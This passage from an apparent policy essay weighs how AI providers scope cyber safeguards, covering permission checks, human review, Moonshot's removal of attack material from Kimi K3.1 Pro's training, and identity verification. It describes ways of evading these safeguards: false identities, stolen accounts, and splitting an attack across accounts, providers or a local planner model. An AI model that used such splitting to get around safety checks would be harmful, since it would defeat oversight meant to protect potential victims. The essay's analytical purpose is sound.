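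Requiring evidence of permission works much better for attacks on live systems than for analysis of binaries. Nobody can get permission from an anonymous malware author or from a manufacturer that has closed down. The US copyright exemption for security research doesn't require the manufacturer's permission, as long as the researcher acquired the device lawfully, so a provider that demanded permission for every decompiled function would be stricter than the law. Having the source code doesn't prove ownership, since the code could be open source or stolen.

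### Reviewing requests instead of blocking them

Irregular recommends that providers start with basic monitoring, learn how people use the system, and add more complicated rules later. A provider would grant provisional access and have people review some of the activity, including refused requests.

The main advantage is that defenders get an answer immediately. Reviewers can also see patterns across requests that a filter judging one request at a time would miss. A single question about a crash reveals little about the user, but the pattern is much more worrying if the same account then asks for an exploit and searches for companies that run the product. Irregular suggests giving some weight to a long history of defensive work, though this would put newcomers at a disadvantage.

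The main weakness is that the review happens after the assistant has answered. This is acceptable when the answer explains a function, but much less so when it is a finished exploit, which someone could use before anyone looked at the log.

Monitoring also requires the provider to keep and sometimes read confidential work. Most customers of Amazon's cloud service Bedrock can't join Anthropic's program yet, because Bedrock doesn't support human review of flagged activity.

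### Removing attack material from training

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, tried a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor it announced in October 2026 and planned to release as an open-weight model. Because Moonshot would not be able to control downloaded copies, it tried to limit what the model learned. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company did not want its open models to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability."

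Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting flaws as its later training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. The company removed both and kept the general coding material.

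Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. In its internal test, a model receives a short hint and the source code and binary of a program with a recently disclosed flaw. The model has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choice, with the program's usual protections on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also includes Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models.

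| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 percent |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7 percent |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But they reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, and the released model still solved four out of five tasks. Someone who wanted a slightly better exploit writer could download DeepSeek's model instead. So Moonshot may have met its modest goal of not pushing the frontier, but it did not prevent attackers from getting a model that can write exploits.

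Trained refusals might not have done better. According to NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations when the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes evaluated it.

How much the cuts hinder defenders is also unclear. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent, so the model clearly kept its general coding ability. That score doesn't measure how well the model explains malware or repairs flaws compared with the version trained without the cuts. The same knowledge is useful for attack and defense, so some loss of defensive ability is likely.

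### How each option treats four people

The options look quite different depending on who needs help. The table considers each option on its own, although providers normally combine several.

| | Independent researcher without an employer | Responder during an incident at night | Researcher abroad | Attacker with a false identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Gets analysis but no exploits | Gets help at once, unless attack code in the log triggers the filter | Same treatment as anyone else | Gets analysis; has to disguise or split up the rest |
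| Identity | Usually limited to the lower tier | Gets help only if someone arranged access beforehand | Depends on the country and the document | Gets looser filters |
| Permission | Can show a receipt or a public bounty program | Has little time to prove anything | Has documents that may be harder to check | Can forge a contract but has trouble proving control of a victim's system |
| Monitoring | Gets answers, but unusual work may attract attention | Gets answers at once | Same treatment as anyone else | Gets answers until someone notices |
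| Training | Gets a model that is weaker at exploits | Same | Same | Same, or switches to another model |

Identity checks work poorly for independent researchers because Anthropic and OpenAI generally reserve exploit development for organizations. Even access to the lower tier can be unpredictable. In a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher at a large company describes applying to OpenAI for personal research. OpenAI rejected the application even though the outside identity check had succeeded and Anthropic had verified the researcher instantly. Evidence of permission could help independent researchers more, because bounty programs usually publish which products researchers may test. A provider could check the target against that list whether or not the researcher had an employer.

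The responder needs help within minutes, so any check that starts during the incident is too slow. Approval in advance helps, but on business accounts an administrator usually has to switch on each person's access, and may be asleep if the incident happens at night. Access can also disappear. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user reports losing OpenAI's approval one day after getting it, and another user describes the same problem. These are only two reports, but a security team would be wise to test its access regularly.

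A genuine ID may not be enough for a researcher abroad. OpenAI requires an original government ID from a supported country. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a user with a Korean national ID and another in Saudi Arabia, a supported country, describe failed checks. Anthropic also considers an organization's legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. That concern is reasonable for some governments, but the researcher can't do anything about it. Open-weight models are the obvious alternative, but they may also become harder to get. In October, China proposed restricting exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne.

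The strongest argument against relying on identity alone is that an attacker who passes the check with a false identity gets more help than an ordinary user. How much more depends on the tier. OpenAI's lower tier completed only 2 percent of advanced offensive requests in the company's own test, so a false passport alone would not get an attacker much help with exploits. The higher tiers require evidence about a company, which is harder to fake, although an attacker might steal a genuine member's account instead. Proof of control is more robust, because someone with a forged passport still can't run a command on the victim's server unless they have already broken into it.

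### What the comparison with IDA Pro and Ghidra implies

The comparison with reverse-engineering tools is most relevant when an assistant explains code that those tools have already exposed. The assistant makes the code faster to understand, and easier for novices, but a user with enough time and skill could work out its meaning unaided. A provider therefore has good reason to allow explanations, summaries and suggested names by default, without an identity check.

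The case for treating an assistant like existing tools is weaker when it assesses a crash. A debugger shows which memory the program overwrote, but the analyst has to decide whether an attacker could exploit that. An assistant that makes this decision does more than the debugger, but developers need the same decision made all the time, so monitoring seems a better fit than blocking.

IDA and Ghidra don't write exploits, so their free availability is little help in deciding whether an assistant should. They are even less relevant to autonomous exploitation, in which an agent chooses a target, adapts its attack and carries it out, because a decompiler does nothing comparable.

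Linder and colleagues suggest, as a possible extension, distinguishing between helping a user and acting on the user's behalf. This would be useful because actions are often easier to observe than intentions. The provider of a hosted model can see whether an agent has asked to decompile a local file or to connect to an outside server. The distinction isn't perfect, since a user could disguise a real target as a lab machine.

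The comparison also doesn't cover the scale at which agents can work, so safeguards that allow explanations by default could still limit mass searches by unverified accounts.

### Attacks assembled from harmless steps

The main objection to allowing analysis by default is that someone can build an attack from requests that each look harmless. Irregular gives the example of a port scanner, which looks for services that a computer offers to the network. A user could assemble the scanner by asking separately for a script that lists the ports and for code that connects to one of them.

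Linder and colleagues cite the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. They write that individual requests in such a campaign may contribute little but can together supply decisive parts of an attack. They accept that rating requests one at a time is "necessary but not sufficient." Under their scheme, raters consider the most an answer could contribute to any reasonable attack, but a rater who took this too far would treat ordinary debugging as dangerous.

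The most direct response is to monitor for patterns across requests. An attacker can counter this by spreading the work over several accounts or providers. Identity checks make extra accounts harder to get, but they don't help one provider see what happens at another.

AI agents have weakened another reply, that joining the pieces takes skill and so splitting up an attack mostly benefits people who need the least help. A local model might now plan the attack, send the difficult but harmless-looking parts to a stronger hosted model, and assemble the answers.

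A provider can also focus on the steps that are hardest to disguise, such as producing a working exploit or connecting to a victim's computer. Most serious intrusions include at least one of these. An attacker could use an open-weight model for that step, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's score suggests this would often work for known flaws. But the attacker would then be relying on a weaker model for the hardest part.

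The objection is strong enough to rule out judging each request in isolation. It is a much weaker reason to block explanations of code, because almost any step in software analysis could be part of an attack, and Ghidra has performed some of those steps for years.

### How to judge whether a safeguard is well scoped

Every safeguard will block some defenders and miss some attackers, so a provider should publish both error rates. To estimate the rate of mistaken blocks, it could ask outside security professionals to label a random sample of blocked requests for each type of work. The professionals won't always agree, as the expert ratings in CyberDualEval showed, so the provider should publish their disagreements too.

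Random samples are much less useful for finding missed attackers, because attackers are rare. A provider could instead pay testers to attempt prohibited work, for example by splitting up requests or applying with false identities. The results would show how often each layer fails, though real attackers might be better or worse than the testers.

Anthropic has mostly published targets for approval times. In July it aimed to answer within two business days, and in October within seven. By December it had set a target of two days for its lowest tier. Actual times would be more informative, especially for the slowest tenth of applications and for individuals and people abroad, because a good average could hide weeks-long waits for some groups.

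A provider should also publish how many people appeal and how often they win. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said the company expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake, and offered an appeal form. If many appeals succeed, the first decisions are probably poor. A small number of appeals is harder to interpret, because people may have given up or switched to another model. Speed matters too, since an answer after a week might satisfy a bounty hunter but would be useless to the responder.

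Finally, a provider should report results for each task, such as explaining malware, judging crashes, repairing flaws and writing exploits. It would be best to run the same model with and without the safeguard, count completed jobs, and measure the extra time that blocks and weaker fallback models cause. A well-scoped safeguard would sharply reduce success at writing exploits but barely affect malware analysis. Maier suggests asking other developers for the kind of comparison Moonshot made. That would be a good start, but Moonshot's comparison covers only exploits, so other developers would also need to include defensive work.
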